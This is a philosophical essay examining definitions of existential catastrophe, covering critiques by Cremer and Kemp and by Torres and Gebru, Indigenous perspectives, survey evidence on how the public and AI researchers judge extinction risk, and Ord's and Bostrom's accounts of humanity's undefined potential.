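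The highlights at the start of the 2024 chapter go further than the 2021 abstract, claiming that defining existential risk by a loss of value "invariably" ties the field to the values of a particular group. This seems too strong. Almost any group would see a loss of value in a future where everyone is in constant agony, and Cremer and Kemp themselves suggest looking for dystopias that most theories reject. It would be more accurate to say that the danger of favouring one group's values grows as a definition reaches beyond those cases. Cremer and Kemp would reduce this danger by separating the study of risks from the ethics of extinction and of different kinds of society.

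### Whether the definition opposes slowing technology

A transhumanist may see slower technological progress as a danger, while someone who fears new weapons may see it as a safeguard. Suppose every country agreed to ban machines more intelligent than people, and the ban lasted forever. If humanity could not reach technological maturity without such machines, the agreement would count as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's classification. Ord likewise warns of "desired dystopias", in which an ideology might lead people to "completely renounce further technological progress". Cremer and Kemp call this a trap, because we must either develop technologies so dangerous that we need constant surveillance to survive them, or stop and suffer a catastrophe by definition.

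Accepting the definition commits people to less than critics suggest, because stagnation counts as an existential catastrophe only if it is permanent. Someone who accepted all four of Bostrom's classes could still support a moratorium of a thousand years. The definition would give them a reason to oppose a ban only if humanity could never lift it.

Many researchers seem to dismiss bans mainly because they believe bans would not work. Cremer and Kemp call this view technological determinism, and say it is unclear whether it is a factual belief or a preference for progress. As a counterexample, they cite weather modification, which the United States used in the Vietnam War to lengthen the monsoon and disrupt enemy supplies. A treaty agreed in 1976 seems to have curtailed further research. One treaty doesn't show that countries would give up something as profitable as advanced artificial intelligence,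 but it counts against the claim that nobody can ever stop a technology. People can argue about this evidence without first agreeing on what a good future is.

Ord considers artificial intelligence the largest source of existential risk over the next hundred years, but *The Precipice* recommends research on aligning advanced systems with human values instead of delaying or stopping their development. Cremer and Kemp suspect that this recommendation reflects either technological determinism or a wish to have the technology. Either explanation is possible, but neither follows from Ord's definition of existential catastrophe. Two people who agreed with him about the danger and the definition could still disagree about delaying development if only one of them expected rival countries to ignore a delay.

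Estimates like Ord's also make "techno-utopian" an odd name for these researchers. He puts the chance of existential catastrophe over the coming century at one in six, and Bostrom has put it above one in four, while estimates of the risk of extinction from natural causes are around 0.05 per cent a century or less. Cremer and Kemp, who report these figures, attribute most of the difference to human activities, including new technologies. People who think technology is the most likely cause of our ruin are hardly optimistic about it. The name better describes the future they hope for. Bostrom called one of his essays *Letter from Utopia*, and someone can believe that a utopia is possible while thinking that we will probably never reach it. But many people who study existential risk have no particular future in mind and only want to prevent catastrophe.

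Cremer and Kemp also fear that governments could use existential risk to justify emergency powers. Their best example is the threat of nuclear war, which led the United States to adopt much greater secrecy and give the President sole authority to launch an attack. This is a serious warning, but it doesn't count against the techno-utopian definition in particular. American officials made those changes decades before Bostrom defined existential risk, without needing a theory about posthumans. A definition that covered only extinction would be just as easy to misuse, while one that also covers permanent dictatorship at least counts one possible result of such powers as a catastrophe.

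### Torres and the TESCREAL ideologies

Émile Torres, who co-wrote a history of the field with Beard, has become one of the field's harshest critics. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, quotes a definition of existential risk by Torres that is more openly techno-utopian than Bostrom's. The definition covers any event that permanently prevents us from using a large part of the universe's resources to create astronomical amounts of what we value. Torres now argues that thinking in these terms is dangerous. Cremer and Kemp credit Torres and the philosopher Peter Singer with the point that almost any action may seem justified if it improves our chance of surviving to expand beyond Earth.

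Bostrom's figures show how someone could try to justify mass killing. Suppose his estimate of 10^52 future lives has only a 1 per cent chance of being correct. Reducing the risk of losing them by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would still save 10^30 lives in expectation, so it would apparently be worth killing a billion people to achieve it. This conclusion depends not only on the definition but also on adding up lives, multiplying them by minute probabilities, and assuming that killing is wrong only because of the welfare lost. Someone who believes that we may never kill innocent people can call the loss of those future lives an existential catastrophe and still refuse to kill to prevent it. But Torres is right that having a term for the worst thing that could happen encourages people to look for exceptions to ordinary morality, as "national security" does.

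Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru attacked a broader target in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru's research institute, DAIR, dates it to 2023 on its page *TESCREAL*. Extropianism and cosmism are closely related to transhumanism. Singularitarians expect superintelligent machines to transform the world abruptly, and rationalists belong to a movement for better reasoning that formed around forums such as LessWrong. Gebru and Torres argue that these ideologies motivate much of the effort to build artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that can do almost anything a human mind can. They trace the values behind that effort to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century, and say that the movement's racism, ableism and other prejudices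 remain widespread among the people building these systems. In their view, talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps those people evade accountability. They recommend that researchers build systems for well-defined tasks, because such systems can be tested for safety.

The historical connection to eugenics is real in at least some cases. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was also a prominent eugenicist. Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks includes "dysgenic pressures", a eugenicist's term for the supposed decline of a population's inherited abilities, though he thought other developments would make the issue moot long before it mattered.

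Still, an idea's origin does not settle its meaning. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistical concept of correlation, but someone who calculates a correlation today is not practising eugenics. *The TESCREAL Bundle* criticises ideologies, and Globaia, an organisation that has published a summary of the paper, notes that not everyone associated with those ideologies holds all the views the paper describes. To show that the definition of existential catastrophe is eugenicist, a critic would have to find the ranking of people in the definition itself.

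The charge applies, if anywhere, to Bostrom's claim that permanently ruling out any transformation of human biology may itself be an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp worry that enhancement could create a caste system, with a genetic elite ruling everyone else. Bostrom could reply that such a world may be a flawed realization. But disabled people who have heard others describe their lives as mistakes to correct may reasonably want to know who decides which changes are improvements. The definition's history is a good reason to ask that question, but neither its history nor its word for an improvement, "desirable", answers it.

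### Ripples and genocide

Critics of the field often quote a passage from Bostrom's 2002 paper. It lists events such as the two world wars, the Black Death and AIDS, and says that, though tragic for the people immediately affected, they are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life" from the perspective of humankind as a whole. Bostrom explains that none of them much changed the total amount of human suffering or happiness, or determined humanity's long-term fate. A later version, published by the technology think tank IEET, keeps the "ripples" phrase and the point about humanity's fate but omits the sentence about total suffering.

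The point about our fate is doubtful even on Bostrom's own terms. He counts the first atomic bomb test as the first man-made existential risk, and the bomb was a product of the Second World War, so the war seems to have mattered a great deal to humanity's long-term prospects. As Cremer and Kemp say, whether a single global catastrophe can alter humanity's path is one of the great unanswered questions of history.

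The point about total suffering depends on the comparison. If seventy million people died in the war, that is less than a hundred-millionth of the 10^16 future lives in Bostrom's smallest estimate, but on that scale the deaths of a billion people would also be a ripple. A measure that makes everything in history look negligible may be useful for comparing extinction with other disasters. But it is a poor guide to how terrible those disasters were, and the word "mere" encourages readers to use it as one.

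Bostrom's classification of genocide has attracted similar criticism. He sorts risks by how many people they threaten and by whether the victims could recover. He classes a genocide that annihilates a people as a "local terminal" risk, and adds that this "happened to several Indian nations". *Endgame Philosophy* accuses him of callousness and of coming dangerously close to rationalising the suffering of oppressed peoples on the grounds that something of humanity would survive. The accusation is partly unfair. "Terminal" is his most severe category, so genocide differs from an existential catastrophe only in the number of people it threatens. He also says that the ten-year Nazi-style regime he calls endurable might be terminal for the ethnic groups it persecuted.

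A better argument in the same chapter is that genocide concerns humanity as a whole. Its perpetrators want to remove some ways of being human from the Earth for good, and the chapter suggests that this already fits Bostrom's idea of a permanent constraint on humanity's potential. Whether it fits depends on what makes the future valuable. Suppose David thinks humanity's future matters because it will contain a thousand distinct ways of life, all equally valuable and none replaceable by another. If conquerors destroy six hundred of them, 60 per cent of the expected value is lost on his view, even if the population recovers within a century and everyone is healthy and rich. If Greaves's threshold is set at 50 per cent, the conquest is an existential catastrophe. A totalist who looks only at welfare may find that almost nothing has been lost in the long run. So treating the destruction of peoples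 as a merely local loss, whatever its scale, also requires a value judgement, though it looks like simple counting.

The definition of existential catastrophe also affects which research looks neglected. In 2013, Bostrom complained that a search of an academic database had found about 900 papers on dung beetles but fewer than 50 on human extinction. *Endgame Philosophy* reports a similar search from March 2020, which found 2,103 on dung beetles, 100 on human extinction and 7,166 on genocide. If genocide is part of the subject, the subject is much less neglected than Bostrom thought, and existential risk researchers have overlooked a large literature.

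### Peoples whose worlds have already ended

The Potawatomi philosopher Kyle Whyte describes a catastrophe of this kind from the perspective of those who lived through it. In *Climate Change an Unprecedentedly Old Catastrophe*, Whyte (2019) recounts how the United States forced some Potawatomi to move from the Great Lakes to the Great Plains in the nineteenth century, where they had to adapt quickly to a different climate and ecosystem. In *Indigenous science (fiction) for the Anthropocene*, Whyte (2018) points out that colonialism has already brought Indigenous peoples many of the things others most fear from climate change, including the collapse of ecosystems, forced relocation and the disintegration of cultures. He reports a view that Indigenous people already live in what their ancestors would have considered a dystopia. If a people permanently loses access to a plant or animal central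 to its culture, the loss may be comparable for its members to the extinction of the species.

Whyte is writing about stories of climate crisis, not Bostrom's definition, but *Endgame Philosophy* extends Whyte's point to existential risk. It argues that calling the present danger unprecedented diminishes both past violence and what Indigenous communities know about surviving it. Bostrom can answer that nobody before 1945 could have killed every human being, which is true, and that the destruction of one people does not make the destruction of all peoples less new. This answer is less convincing about collapse and dystopia than about extinction, since many peoples have already been through the first two. A definition that treats collapse and dystopia as future possibilities for "humanity" can make that history hard to see.

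Mitchell and Chaudhury (2020), in *Worlding beyond ‘the’ ‘end’ of ‘the world’*, ask "whose world, exactly, is expected to end?" They argue that popular writing on human extinction and global catastrophe is motivated less by a general concern for the future than by the aim of "securing white futures". They contrast this writing with visions of the future by Black and Indigenous writers and other people of colour. Ali, in *“White Crisis” and/as “Existential Risk”*, similarly connects fears about artificial intelligence with an effort to maintain white dominance, though he allows that this may be only rhetoric.

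Mitchell and Chaudhury also criticise the economist Robin Hanson, who had suggested stocking underground refuges with hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers because they would know how to live without industry if a disaster killed everyone else. Mitchell and Chaudhury took this as a proposal to imprison and enslave people of colour. In *Bizarre Accusations*, Hanson replies that he meant to hire volunteers of any race, and asks how repopulating the world with people of colour could promote whiteness. He is surely right about what he proposed, but he doesn't address their other complaint, which is that he describes history as an advance through stages, from foraging to farming to industry, and expects the survivors to repeat it. Someone can hold that view without any racial motive, and it resembles Bostrom's view of stagnation, on which a people that stays at an earlier stage has failed.

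Knowing whether these writers' motive was to protect white people's futures would not tell us which events the definition covers. The more useful criticism is that the definition gives humanity a single potential. In *Against New-Worlding*, a dissertation on climate fiction, Oliver-Cormier (2025) grants that it is understandable to describe global crises at the scale of humanity, but argues that doing so can serve a colonial vision of the world. An asteroid threatens everyone, so it is reasonable to speak of humanity when discussing one. Potential is different because peoples may want incompatible things from the future. A society that wants to live with a particular river and the animals around it cannot share a planet with one that wants to convert the planet into computers.

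Whyte's account of Anishinaabe traditions, which the Potawatomi share, gives an alternative to technological maturity. In the Anishinaabe migration story, as explained by another scholar he quotes, there is always a destination but it keeps changing, and no place is forever the one home of one people. The Anishinaabe traditionally changed their institutions with the seasons, so that different groups held authority at different times of year. By this standard, a civilisation that settled permanently into one arrangement might look stagnant however advanced its technology was. This view is compatible with concern for the future. Whyte says many Indigenous peoples ask how to be good ancestors and try to imagine what later generations would think of their choices.

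In 2002, Bostrom judged whether a loss was terminal by whether its victims could still live the sort of life they aspire to. That test would count much of what Whyte describes as terminal, and it would not require anyone to value technology. But it can be applied to humanity as a whole only if people's aspirations have something in common, and neither Bostrom nor his critics have yet shown how much they have in common.

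## Survey evidence on public values and question wording

Cremer and Kemp cite two surveys as indirect evidence that few people share the values behind the usual definitions of existential catastrophe. In one, 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, and only some consequentialists are total utilitarians. The other, from 2007, collected 760 responses from members of the World Transhumanist Association, and Cremer and Kemp report that 90 per cent of the respondents were male. That describes the association's members but doesn't show how many other people would agree with them. A few psychologists have since asked the public directly about human extinction. Most respondents thought extinction would be bad, but few thought it would be much worse than a disaster that kills most people, unless they first read that humanity would otherwise have a long and happy future.

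### Parfit's comparison

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, first asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78 per cent said that it would. They then tested a prediction by Parfit, who believed that the difference between killing nearly everyone and killing everyone was greater than the difference between killing nobody and killing nearly everyone, but expected most people to disagree. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 per cent of the world's population, and one that immediately kills everybody. Most put no catastrophe first and the death of everybody last. The researchers asked these people whether the difference in badness was greater between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dead, or between 80 per cent dead and everybody dead. They counted anyone who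 chose the second as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

Parfit's three outcomes were peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Schubert and colleagues dropped "peace" because they thought its positive associations might affect the answers, and dropped nuclear war because they saw no reason to specify the kind of catastrophe. They also lowered 99 per cent to 80 to make recovery more plausible. The second and third outcomes therefore differ by a fifth of the world's population rather than a hundredth, so the experiment doesn't test exactly what Parfit predicted.

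The main study randomly divided 1,251 British participants into five groups. The control group read the three outcomes as described. A second group read about zebras instead of people, and a third read about catastrophes that sterilise people instead of killing them. A fourth read the original outcomes, was reminded to consider the long-term consequences, and was told that humanity could have a long future unless it went extinct. The fifth read that humanity, if it survived, would live for a very long time in a future "better than today in every conceivable way". The researchers repeated the study with 855 Americans, and ran the control and fifth versions with 196 Oxford students and 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order.

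| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People committed to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% (50 of 213) | 19% (27 of 144) | 37% (24 of 65) | 86% (24 of 28) |
| Zebras | 44% (98 of 221) | 35% (55 of 159) | not asked | not asked |
| Sterilisation | 47% (97 of 208) | 29% (44 of 153) | not asked | not asked |
| Reminder of a long future | 50% (97 of 193) | 39% (58 of 147) | not asked | not asked |
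| Very good future | 77% (165 of 215) | 67% (105 of 157) | 77% (63 of 82) | 95% (35 of 37) |

The percentages leave out people who ranked the outcomes in some other order. The contrast remains when everyone in the British groups is included: the share is 19 per cent in the control group and 67 per cent in the group with a very good future.

Schubert and colleagues infer from the zebra and sterilisation versions that people in the control group focus on the victims. By that standard, killing 80 per cent of people does most of the harm of killing everyone. The British results fit this explanation well. The American sterilisation results support it less strongly, because the increase from 19 to 29 per cent narrowly missed statistical significance.

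The last column supports Cremer and Kemp, because people committed to the cause answered the plain question very differently from the public. Only 28 of them, recruited through a newsletter and social media groups, answered this control version, but the gap is too large to dismiss. The gap is much smaller when everyone reads about the same wonderful future, so part of the disagreement may be about what the future will be like rather than how much losing it would matter.

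### What the imagined future adds

When given no description of the future, the 183 Americans in the first study expected it to be about as good as the present. Their average answer was 4.48 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant "about as good". The better they expected the future to be, the worse they thought extinction would be (a fairly strong correlation of 0.51). Most people in the larger studies seem to accept that losing a wonderful future would be worse than losing 80 per cent of the people now alive, but they don't assume, as many researchers in the field do, that the future will be wonderful.

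The reminder of a long future raised the British share from 23 to 50 per cent, and the description of a very good future raised it to 77. Schubert and colleagues attribute the second increase to the quality of the future. They are probably largely right, but the two texts also differ in other ways. Recovery was only a possibility in the reminder but a certainty in the text about the good future. The second text also said that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture forever, which might have changed the answers of people who care about culture.

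A strict person-affecting view can't easily explain why most people in the last version found extinction uniquely bad. On that view, the deaths of four fifths of humanity are worse than the deaths of the remaining fifth, and happy people who would have been born later make no difference. But the answers don't show that the participants were totalists. Scheffler could give the same answer because extinction destroys what we value, and Frick could give it because humanity is valuable for its own sake. To separate these views from totalism, the researchers would have had to vary the number of future people, for instance by asking whether losing a trillion good lives is much worse than losing a billion.

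The good future in the experiment also left out everything that makes Bostrom's examples controversial, namely software minds, redesigned bodies and settlements around other stars. It had no wars, crime or depression, and people were much happier than today. A participant could therefore picture the fair society that makes no technological progress and find its loss uniquely bad. These results support including *desirable* in a definition of existential catastrophe, but not treating technological maturity as the measure of what is desirable.

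### New people and other countries

Totalists think that adding a happy person makes the world better, other things being equal. When Schubert and colleagues asked the 183 Americans about this, the average answer was 4.45 out of 7, slightly towards agreement. Those who agreed were somewhat more likely to find extinction bad, though the correlation was only 0.22. Cremer and Kemp summarise a separate study by Caviola and colleagues as finding "context-dependent support for adding future people". So the public does not clearly reject this part of totalism, but it does not seem to hold the view firmly enough for anyone to assume it on the public's behalf.

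In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked Americans and people in China whether human extinction within the next hundred years would be good, bad or neither, and compared their answers.

| Sample | Bad | Neither | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 185 Americans, 2022 | 69% | 25% | 7% |
| 143 people in China, 2023 | 70% | 21% | 9% |
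| 251 Americans, 2024 | 66% | 27% | 7% |

Responses were very similar across the countries. Greaves's benchmark assumes that extinction would be enormously bad, but about three in ten participants did not call it bad. Most also imagined a catastrophe with a great deal of suffering. Participants considered painful extinction worse than painless extinction, though on average they thought both were bad. Among possible reasons why extinction would be bad, Americans gave the most support to the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who die, which is the only one of the three that is mainly about the victims.

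Surveys give some support to Bostrom's claim that most people would favour reducing the risk. The median American thought that the world spends 2 per cent of its income on preventing extinction and that it should spend 11 per cent. However, the priority people give to prevention depends heavily on how they are asked. In 2022, 63 per cent of the Americans surveyed agreed that preventing extinction should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general". In 2024, a different American sample ranked eight issues by importance, and preventing extinction came sixth on average, behind law and order and ahead of transport. The second group had to rank extinction against issues such as healthcare, while the first considered it on its own.

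Coleman and colleagues also tried teaching people to reason as many longtermists do. Some of the 568 Americans in the experiment spent ten to fifteen minutes learning to multiply the size of a harm by its probability, then used that method to answer questions about extinction. They gave extinction no more priority than people without the training, and their median estimate of its probability was lower, at 5 per cent instead of 12. Perhaps the trained participants could not apply the method to extinction, or perhaps everyone already reasoned roughly that way. The result suggests that most people do not come to care about extinction by calculating expected value.

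All of these participants live in Britain, the United States or China, and the Chinese sample is a small group from an online panel. The samples leave out India, Africa, Latin America and the Muslim-majority countries. The two papers also do not compare Christians, Muslims, Hindus, Buddhists and people of no religion. Religion could affect even how people understand the question. Coleman and colleagues note that many religious traditions describe temporary catastrophes at the end of an age, and someone who expects a new world afterwards may not think of human extinction as the loss of the future.

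The evidence on radical enhancement has a similar gap, since Cremer and Kemp's 2007 survey covered only members of a transhumanist association. Schubert and colleagues, despite their title, limited their experiments to extinction and set aside other ways humanity could lose its potential. So we have some evidence on whether people see extinction as unlike other disasters, but almost none on whether they would see a permanent plateau that way.

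### Whether the public could be wrong

Surveys can establish whether people share a value, but not whether that value is right. If 90 per cent of people thought a fair society that had plateaued was as bad as extinction, the definition would not rest on rare values, but someone who admired that society could still be right. Cremer and Kemp want studies of public intuitions to constrain theoretical work, and say that experts who dismiss those intuitions need strong arguments.

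Schubert and colleagues make one such argument, suggesting that the control group's answers may not reflect considered views, because many people judged differently after a reminder of the long term. In both large samples, people who did better on a test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad.

This argument is weaker than it looks. If a researcher had reminded people of the more than six billion who die when a catastrophe kills 80 per cent of the population, and described some of their deaths, fewer participants might have found extinction uniquely bad. She could then have said that the rest were neglecting the victims. Both reminders are true. We can't decide which answer is better considered without a view about how much the victims and the future each matter, which the survey was supposed to help us find out. The test has a similar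 limit, since people who are careful with puzzles do not necessarily have correct values.

### How AI Impacts asks about catastrophe

Surveys of artificial intelligence researchers raise a different problem, because the respondents estimate the probability of a catastrophe that the question defines. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the best-known series since 2016. For the first survey, AI Impacts divided the possible long-run effects of machines that outperform humans into five classes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a median probability of 5 per cent for the worst class.

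Later surveys kept that question and added others. One was how likely it is that progress in AI will lead to human extinction or to a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, everyone in the 2023 survey was assigned the question about extremely bad outcomes and, at random, one of three versions of the question about extinction or disempowerment. One version covered only the next hundred years. The median answer was 10 per cent for one of these four questions and 5 per cent for the other three.

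The two main wordings cover different events. If a few people used AI to rule everyone else forever, that would surely be "extremely bad", but arguably the human species would not have lost power, since some of its members would have all of it. If machines governed the world permanently and everyone lived in comfort, that would sound like permanent disempowerment, but some respondents would not call it bad. Respondents also have to decide whether the disempowerment is "similarly" severe to extinction, which is much the same comparison that Greaves's formula requires. A permanent plateau probably fits neither wording, so neither question measures existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense.

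AI Impacts takes the similar medians as a sign of a robust result. The medians do show that the answer depends little on which of these phrases respondents read, but two people can both answer 5 per cent while thinking of different futures. The medians also hide some variation between questions. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports the 2023 results, the share of respondents who gave at least a 10 per cent chance ranged from 38 to 51 per cent, depending on the question.

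AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, updates the 2023 figures with results from a December 2024 survey. The median answer to the general question about extinction or disempowerment doubled from 5 to 10 per cent, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report. The mean rose much less, to 18.3 per cent from the 16.2 per cent that *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites for 2023. The median can rise this sharply if most people choose round numbers such as 5 and 10, because it jumps from one to the other as soon as just over half answer 10 or more. With the three versions combined, 51 per cent did so in the new survey.

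The same survey shows larger wording effects elsewhere. Respondents gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but for the automation of every occupation the year was 2098. Portfolio reports that the survey team is not sure why the gap is so large. It also cites a different study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern when they could write any answer. Someone can consistently give extinction a 10 per cent chance and worry more about something else, but a reader who saw only one of these figures would get a very different impression of the field from a reader who saw only the other.

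Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to the framing of the extinction question. Critics also suspect that people already worried about AI are more likely to take part. AI Impacts answers this suspicion well by pointing out that in 2023, respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same median, 5 per cent. This does not answer the objection to the framing, because these respondents read the same questions as everyone else.

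The effect of wording is difficult to isolate when researchers change other things at the same time. The study of a public event at Harvard added the word "unimpeded" to the question and offered ranges instead of a blank space. The audience's mean estimate before the event was 50.5 per cent. But the audience had chosen to attend a discussion of AI risk, and the event took place more than two years after the 2023 survey, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the wording.

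### One in six

Readers often drop the second half of a definition. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* omits "disempowerment" from its headline and opens by saying that AI might "wipe out humanity". The researchers' 5 per cent estimate covered a broader set of outcomes, so their estimate for extinction alone could have been lower.

Coleman and colleagues asked people how likely it was that humanity would go extinct, "such that no human being will ever live anymore". The median answers were 5 per cent in the United States and 15 per cent in China. The researchers describe these as comparable to "the estimates of extinction experts", and cite Ord's book as one of two sources. Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe over the coming century at one in six, or about 17 per cent, which is close to the Chinese median. But his figure also includes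 permanent dystopias and collapses from which civilisation never recovers, and people would survive in both. If half of his one in six were extinction, his estimate for extinction would be about 8 per cent, roughly half the Chinese median.

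## Leaving the good future undefined

The surveys don't show that people agree about what a good future would contain, and philosophers disagree about it. One response is to define an existential catastrophe as the permanent destruction of humanity's ability to choose a good future, without saying which future it should choose. Someone who wants to settle space and someone who wants a quiet life on Earth could then support the same precautions, since neither can get what they want if humanity loses the ability to choose. Ord and Bostrom have each developed a version of this idea.

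### Ord's three phases

According to Cremer and Kemp, Ord takes humanity's potential to be the entire set of possible futures, and leaves it to later generations to work out what that potential is. The forum post *What is existential security*, which quotes *The Precipice* at length, describes Ord's proposed three-phase strategy. Humanity first reaches existential security, "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". It then enters the long reflection, a period in which people work out together what future to aim for. Humanity sets about achieving its potential only in the third phase.

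Reaching security involves two tasks. Humanity has to get out of immediate danger, which Ord compares to fighting the latest fire. It also has to build lasting safeguards, so that fire never again poses a serious threat. A low risk in each century is not enough, because small risks add up over a long future. At 1 per cent per century, humanity would last another hundred centuries on average, only 5 per cent of the time it has already survived. But suppose the risk falls by a tenth every century, from 1 per cent to 0.9, then 0.81, and so on. The chance of getting through every century is then

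(1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.009) × (1 − 0.0081) × … ≈ 0.905

so humanity would have a better than 90 per cent chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. Ord describes this as keeping to a risk budget, a fixed total that all generations have to share. The forum post adds that the risk need not keep falling if it is small enough. One chance in 100 trillion per year, over a trillion years, adds up to about 1 per cent.

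This arithmetic doesn't depend on what a good future is, but the figures people put into it depend on what they think one is. Suppose each century brings a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction and a 0.9 per cent chance of a permanent but happy plateau. Someone who counts only extinction as an existential catastrophe will give humanity about a 90 per cent chance of avoiding one for the next hundred centuries. Someone who also counts the plateau will put that chance at about 37 per cent. Although they agree on how likely each outcome is, only the first is likely to think that humanity is safe enough to start reflecting.

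### Bostrom on not knowing what is good

In the 2013 paper, Bostrom first suggests that our present understanding of value may be confused. We may not know what would count as a big win for humanity, and we may be unable even to imagine the best outcomes. If so, he says, there is great option value in preserving our ability to recognise value and steer towards it. Option value is the value of being able to decide later, when we know more. For example, a student who hasn't chosen a career may keep up her mathematics to keep her options open.

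Bostrom would like humanity to reach a state with four features. Humanity would have much greater intelligence, knowledge and judgement, a much greater ability to solve global coordination problems, and much more technology and physical resources. Its values would also not have been corrupted along the way, and ideally would have improved. Coordination and technology give humanity more options, intelligence helps it understand them, and sound values make it more likely to want the good ones. Bostrom thinks that more of one feature is not always better, because a civilisation that acquires certain technologies before it has enough insight and coordination might be doomed.

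Bostrom imagines a fully reliable genie that offers humanity any future it wants. Even if everyone agreed on one, he says, we would still face a potentially serious existential risk, because the future that looked best when we chose it might turn out to be dismally flawed. His argument therefore goes beyond defending freedom of choice, since it implies that humanity could bring about an existential catastrophe by a free and unanimous choice.

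The fourth feature is also hard to apply without taking sides. Suppose a devout population spends three centuries in study and debate, and by the end hardly anyone believes in God. A secular philosopher may say its values have improved, while a believer will say something has corrupted them. Bostrom could instead propose a procedural test that counts values as sound as long as people change them only after hearing good arguments, without drugs, threats or deception. This test would settle many cases, but a believer who thinks faith should not depend on winning arguments has no reason to accept it.

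### Whether we can identify threats before defining potential

Cremer and Kemp argue that Ord's strategy is circular. Humanity is supposed to reach existential security first and work out its potential afterwards, during the long reflection. But we can't tell whether we have reached security unless we know which events would destroy our potential, and for that we need to know what our potential is.

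Leaving the good future undefined does create a circularity, but this causes trouble only in some cases. A surgeon can save an unconscious patient's life without knowing what she wants to do with it. But if he can save her only by amputating a hand, it matters whether she is a pianist. Similarly, we don't need a theory of humanity's potential to see that everyone's death would destroy it, but we need at least part of one to decide whether a permanent plateau would.

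Their objection about dystopias is harder to answer. Ord counts permanent dystopias as existential catastrophes, and calling a future dystopian means taking a moral position, so he can't leave this judgement to the long reflection. Ord might reply that only the loss of choice matters. In an interview with Andy Fitch, he describes "a world in chains", in which a totalitarian regime enslaves people and humanity may never get out. Whether its subjects can escape is a question of fact. But a free society that made slavery permanently impossible would also have lost an option. To treat the two societies differently, Ord has to rely on the word "bad" in his phrase "a bad set of futures", and therefore on the judgement that slavery is worse than freedom. He doesn't yet need to rank different free societies, which would be far more controversial.

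Cremer and Kemp also complain, rightly, that Ord's examples lean towards space settlement. Such examples also appear outside the last chapter of his book. He tells Fitch that humanity could outlast species that have survived for hundreds of millions of years if it found ways to reach other stars, and that foragers who could never rebuild civilisation would have only "very meager options". A reader can set these examples aside and keep the definition, but the period over which Ord measures risk is harder to set aside. It runs until humanity meets some insurmountable limit, such as the death of the last stars. People who chose to stay on Earth would die out when the sun made it uninhabitable, perhaps a billion years from now. That would be extremely early if the limit is the death of the stars, so deciding to stay would almost guarantee an existential catastrophe. But the limit could instead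 be the end of the only planet they wanted to live on, in which case they would have lasted as long as they could.

### Safety measures that close options

Ord's strategy assumes that we can make humanity safe without choosing between conflicting values, and Cremer and Kemp think this is almost certainly false. Even the COVID-19 pandemic, a much smaller crisis, produced clashes over what a good society is. Ord partly agrees. He tells Fitch that if we are determined never to fail even once, our institutions may "protectively overreach" and diminish our potential in a different way, perhaps without our noticing.

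*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced artificial intelligence, puts numbers on such a case. Small terrorist groups have acquired biological weapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero. But it would also permanently reduce cultural and moral diversity and increase authoritarian control, which would make the future 5 per cent less valuable at all later times. The paper divides the effect of any such measure into two parts:

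change in expected value = (P′ − P) × K + P′ × (K′ − K)

P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe without the measure, and K is the expected value of the future without the measure if no existential catastrophe happens. P′ and K′ are the same quantities with the measure. If the future without the government would be worth 100, the first part is 0.01 × 100, a gain of 1, and the second is 1 × (95 − 100), a loss of 5. The government therefore causes a net loss of 4, although Bostrom's maxipok rule recommends it because it reduces existential risk.

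An open-ended definition might help us to estimate P and P′, but we can't use it to determine K and K′. In this example, the government is worth having only if it makes the future less than 1 per cent worse. Someone who values cultural diversity and someone who values order may well disagree about whether the loss is that small. They can't leave the question to the long reflection, because the government would be permanent.

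Making safety measures temporary could soften this conflict. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests that major treaties should lapse unless governments renew them, and that governments could ban space settlement for a time instead of dividing up the resources now. This should work well where waiting is safe, but less well against weapons that small groups can build, since the danger may remain when the treaty lapses. Someone also has to govern in the meantime. Ord writes that once we reach safety "we will have time to think", and Cremer and Kemp ask who "we" are. A government strong enough to keep everyone safe could probably also decide who takes part in that thinking.

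### An asteroid and a ban on enhancement

Defenders of an open-ended definition can answer many of these objections by dropping the requirement that all futures be comparable. They need just a partial ranking, which places one future above another only when nearly every reasonable view does. Bostrom reasons this way about biodiversity. Suppose an event would reduce biodiversity and have no other significant effects. We may be unsure whether biodiversity is valuable for its own sake, but if we are sure that losing it would not be *good*, we have reason to prevent the loss, because nothing counts against preventing it.

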